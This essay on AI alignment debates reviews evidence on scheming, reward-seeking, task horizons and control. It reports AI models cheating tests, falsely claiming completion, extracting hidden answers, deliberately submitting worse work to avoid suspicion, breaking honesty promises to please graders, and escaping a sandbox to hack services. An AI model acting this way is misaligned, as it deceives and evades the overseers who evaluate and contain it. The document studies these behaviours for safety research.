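A mistake in the model of the world would do similar damage. An AI might prove that no information can leave a sealed computer, using a model that includes every cable but leaves out the people who read the screen. The proof would be valid, but the AI could still persuade one of those people to help it. A plan to stop every dangerous AI project would need assumptions about how thousands of people and many governments would react, and no program can check those assumptions.

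*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that ordinary software which people can verify won't outperform machine learning at what it does best. Developers will therefore keep using some systems nobody has verified. The talk still calls verification an important part of the safety portfolio.

Software security suits this approach much better. "No input can make this program write outside its own memory" is a precise statement about code, and it rules out a common type of attack. An AI could rewrite a program and prove that the new version has this property, and people could use the result even if they suspected the AI of scheming. But like other improvements in security, this would raise the danger threshold without ending the acute risk period.

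### How honest researchers can mislead

Most alignment research can't take the form of a proof. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper is about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which people judge badly, making systematic errors.

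Its historical example is the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. They widely believed in it despite a lack of evidence, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give it up. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake, but alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an overconfident safety assessment.

The most important of these tasks is estimating how likely the next AI is to be scheming. Researchers can't safely test this by giving a powerful AI a real opportunity to do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the AI they care about.

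Human researchers make mistakes here too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. Developers train AIs partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AIs also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. The volume of AI-written research could also push reviewers to hurry, and some of it may rely on concepts that no human can follow.

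An AI that has learned what good research looks like from people who share a blind spot can sincerely produce work with the same blind spot. Current models also misbehave in simpler ways when a task is too hard. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Researchers can catch this fairly easily because they know the tasks are impossible, an advantage they wouldn't have with an open research question.

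A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave. To see how much this matters, suppose researchers begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the chance is still 50%, the real figure is

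0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

That is about 5%, or fifty times higher, even though no paper reported a false result. More papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Developers could train AIs on related tasks that people can judge, and hope that the skill carries over. The paper points out that they couldn't directly measure whether it had, since that would require judging the harder task. It suggests practising supervision on questions that experts can judge but other people can't, to see whether a given method helps the non-experts reach the right answer.

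The paper explains how serious errors could get through, but doesn't estimate how often they would. Its case is strongest for the final decision about whether an AI is safe, because that decision requires the most judgement and leaves the least room to recover from a mistake.

### What people can still check

Wentworth gives an example of something that is easier to produce than to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Christiano replied that a client doesn't have to accept every program, and can send back one that may or may not stop and ask for one where the answer is obvious.

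People could treat an AI's work in the same way, using only what arrives in a form they can check. They would lose some good ideas, perhaps including some of the best, but they would keep a lot:

- proofs of statements that people wrote and understand
- software that meets a precise specification
- experiments that others can repeat
- specific flaws in a program, an argument or another AI, which somebody can demonstrate
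- designs for single molecules, which a laboratory can test before anyone uses them
- claims about the present, such as which data centre is secretly training an AI, which inspectors can investigate.

The alignment research that Carlsmith would automate first belongs near the top of this list. However, Wen and colleagues' agents cheated, which showed that experiments need more care than proofs.

Some of these outputs are dangerous even when they are correct. People can easily check an attack on a widely used cipher by running it, but anyone who obtains it can run it too. The people checking such outputs therefore also have to control who gets them.

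People can't check a claim that no flaws remain, a self-replicating machine they are afraid to switch on, or a plan that can be tried only once and depends on how rival governments react. Such a plan is closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because his AI must overcome unwilling developers. If governments had agreed to a halt, they would mostly need inspection tools, secure chips and reports of violations, and people could test each of these before relying on it.

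## Whether usefulness and goal pursuit rise together in trained systems

If people can't check an AI's plan, they can safely follow it only if the AI had no reason to mislead them. In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky could only theorise about whether AIs would acquire such reasons as they became more useful. AIs have since become far more capable, and researchers have begun to test what goals they pursue.

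### Long tasks and wanting

By 2023, language models could write fluent essays and working code, yet they didn't seem to want much. Some people asked when those who had predicted dangerous agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also poor at long-horizon tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects. He claimed their lack of wants and their trouble with long tasks were more or less the same fact.

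Soares used "want" to mean only robustness to obstacles, which he called wanting in the behaviourist sense. Long projects keep producing unforeseen obstacles, so an AI that finishes such a project has to return to its target after each one. He said an AI that could do such tasks without more of this wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise.

He also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that the target needn't be the one developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented birth control. An AI that was very good at removing obstacles might pursue some similar by-product of its training, and people who tried to switch it off would then be another obstacle.

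Christiano disagreed, arguing that a model that can answer "which action would get the most X?" for any X needn't want X, because someone can ask about Y instead and the model will work out how to get Y. If a new prompt gives the system a new goal, people control the goal, whereas arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe rely on people being unable to control or test what it wants. He thought Soares was relying on two meanings of "want", one that any system doing a long task satisfies by definition and another that would lead a system to undermine its overseers.

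Soares's defenders replied that the whole system should be judged, not just the model. They argued that a program pursues a goal if it repeatedly asks a model for the next step, carries out that step and reports the result, even though the model may pursue nothing when it answers a single question. In an earlier comment, Soares had explained why long tasks need a loop like this. If a research project involves 20 experiments in a row, each with three possible results, it could go 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different ways. Nobody could write down a response to each in advance, but a reasoner that sees the results as they arrive only has to respond to the 20 that occur.

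This is a good argument that something in the system must keep replanning, but it doesn't show who must set the target. One commenter compared the model to an employee who thinks only about today's assignment while a manager looks after the long-term plan. Developers might train such a model by having people review each hour of a six-month project and rate how sensible the model's actions looked. The model would learn to act in ways reviewers approve of, and might never develop a goal about how the project turns out.

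A commenter on Soares's side agreed that an AI would be very safe if it wanted only what its prompt told it to want and people could see this. Both commenters thought this transparency would be harder to keep if agents got most of their ability from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people.

Christiano also expected usefulness and wanting to rise together, but for a different reason. He thought an AI that earned high reward in a wide variety of situations would be especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably comes with it. He expected this tendency to increase with general competence and not to depend much on the ability to do long tasks.

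### The forecasts of 2021

Yudkowsky and Soares thought GPT-3 had memorised *shallow* patterns, which work when a new case resembles old ones, and that these were too weak to save or destroy the world. *Deep* patterns are general methods that also solve unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky suspected that just making models like GPT-3 larger would not lead to "GPT-6 which is a true AGI", because they would never learn the deep patterns in training.

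OpenAI has since released a model called GPT-6, but besides making models larger than GPT-3, developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky's forecast was about size alone, so it was never properly tested. His opponents can point to everything language models have done since, including proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He can answer that the newer training supplied deeper patterns. The only agreed way to tell shallow patterns from deep ones is by what a system achieves, so the distinction is more useful for explaining results afterwards than for predicting them.

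Ngo described a more specific case, an AI scientist that loses track of its work after a week or a month. For several years AI was far worse than this at long tasks, and developers have been working ever since to increase the length of the tasks it can handle.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, then run each AI agent on the same tasks six times. They fit a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

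P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The success rate can still vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

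The horizon has grown quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

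METR measures an agent's horizon by how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with a horizon of one working week therefore doesn't necessarily work unattended for a week, so METR's figure doesn't directly test Ngo's prediction that an AI would lose track of its task after days. But the work within a long task does have to be connected, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault, which is close to what Soares meant by obstacles.

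The figures are much less certain for long tasks than for short ones. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks for the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but also warn that measurement is becoming more difficult. Beth Barnes, who took part in the 2021 discussion, co-wrote the paper.

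Cheating also distorts the measurements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so METR couldn't give a single reliable figure.

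A 50% success rate is also far too low for a plan that people can try only once. If *b* were 1, for example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR (2026) says that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. It also notes that most months-long human projects involve working with other people, while its tasks are self-contained.

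Agents do worse when nobody can score the result automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

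This unevenness matters for both sides' predictions. AI is better at work a computer can score than at work that needs judgement, whereas Ngo hoped it would be better at science than at worldly strategy. Alignment research needs both scorable work and judgement, and so would most plans for ending the acute risk period.

### Tasks, rewards and lasting goals

An AI that completes longer tasks shows more wanting in Soares's sense, at least while the task lasts, but this doesn't show whether it has a goal that stays the same when its assignment changes. One of Soares's readers bet that AI would be able to write good novels and remain as "tool-like" as GPT-4, but couldn't offer a definition of "tool-like" that both sides would accept. Another reader thought finding such a definition was almost the whole dispute.

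It helps to separate three things an agent might be pursuing. Suppose someone asks it to repair a program, and a computer grades the repair by running some tests:

- An agent that pursues its *assigned task* tries to make the program work.
- An agent that *seeks reward* tries to satisfy whatever it believes is grading it, and might change the tests if it thought nothing else counted.
- An agent with *lasting goals of its own* wants something that outlives the job, such as more influence later, and might repair the program only so that people continue to trust it.

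All three kinds of agent behave the same way when the tests are good and cheating is hard, so you can't tell which kind an agent is by watching it succeed.

Goals can also carry over from training in unintended ways. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Conspicuous features strongly influenced what the agents pursued there. This supports Soares's second claim, that a trained system may not be pursuing quite what its makers intended.

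### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate reward-seeking from doing what users or developers want by giving a model false beliefs under which the two conflict, then checking which it follows.

For example, a Python program runs the same whether its text is in single or double quotation marks, so the researchers used this choice to test whether a model follows its grader or its users. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides from a world where the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then both copies wrote code. If the copy whose grader preferred double quotation marks used them more often than the other copy did, the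 model was following its grader's preference over its users'.

They used documents because a capable model might disbelieve a strange preference stated in a prompt, or suspect a test. They needed the opposing preference because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority liked assumed that the others liked it too. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

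They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or set either group against an invented European law.

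In another test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
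|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

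This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it covers only one series of models on coding tasks, and those models lacked the safety training OpenAI gives the products it releases. The method also can't distinguish an agent that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases its grader to protect some other goal, which is the possibility Yudkowsky would worry about most.

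The result may not apply to every model either. For a training course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable increase.

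Other models have shown awareness of being graded without any invented documents. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model used strategic awareness to get through a test, which doesn't require a lasting goal, but an AI with such a goal could use the same skill.

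Reward-seeking would be hard to remove by further training, because an agent that correctly guesses what its graders want scores as well as an honest one. Such an agent could also pass alignment tests for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues are most concerned about what it would do once its graders were absent or had no power over it.

### Why varied training might matter

Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it on several training set-ups. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reward-seeking emerges. It proposes that greater training diversity is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely.

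Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 practice runs, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 runs in which training can strengthen it, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only ten. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, could earn reward in all 10,000 runs either way, so more varied tasks favor it over the narrow tricks. In the toy model, if training is varied enough, reward-seeking can win even if it is extremely rare at the start.

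This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that training finds one general method before it finds a separate trick for each problem. It is more precise because it ties the general method's advantage to the variety of training tasks, which developers can measure and change. An AI trained only on physics, as Ngo imagined, would face less pressure toward a general method than one trained on every kind of office work. But companies that want to sell a general agent have good reason to train on varied tasks.

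Developers can also change what they reward. One participant in a discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* argued that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning that is good at achieving outcomes, because it rewards outcomes. Another replied that developers could withhold the reward for a good outcome unless the reasoning behind it was also principled. This might help, though the AI could learn to produce reasoning that merely satisfies whatever judges it.

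The o3 results fit Christiano's prediction somewhat better than Soares's. The model sided with its grader over details as small as quotation marks, which have nothing to do with overcoming obstacles in a long project. o3 also came out between o1 and GPT-5, when agents could handle tasks of a few hours at most. If competence and varied training are enough to produce reward-seeking, keeping an AI's tasks short won't reliably prevent it. Short tasks could still make a reward-seeker safer, because it has little time to do harm if it works for only an hour.

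### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training and announced new security rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August.

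Even under the new rules, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These incidents don't establish what the models were pursuing, because even an agent that cares only about its assignment has a reason to leave its sandbox if something useful is outside. But this is the behaviour Soares described, in which an agent treats a restriction as one more obstacle, and it doesn't require a lasting goal. It also makes limiting what a capable AI can reach less reliable as a safety measure, though people hope to use it as one.

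Much of the record still supports Christiano and Ngo. AI agents have done an enormous amount of useful work, including some alignment research, and none has caused a global catastrophe. People mostly set the agents' goals by telling them what to do. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Christiano had expected AI to become a real help with research before it reached that point, and it did.

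Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that much of this work came from agents trained to get around obstacles, and that the companies that built them have struggled to contain them. No AI has ended the acute risk period, so the record doesn't contradict their view that any AI able to do so would be dangerous. It doesn't confirm that view either, because both sides expected useful work short of that to come first. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that his theory "allowed" a spell of useful but not yet frightening AI. The spell has brought more useful work than he seemed to expect, and the agents doing it have already twice given their makers reason to stop training.
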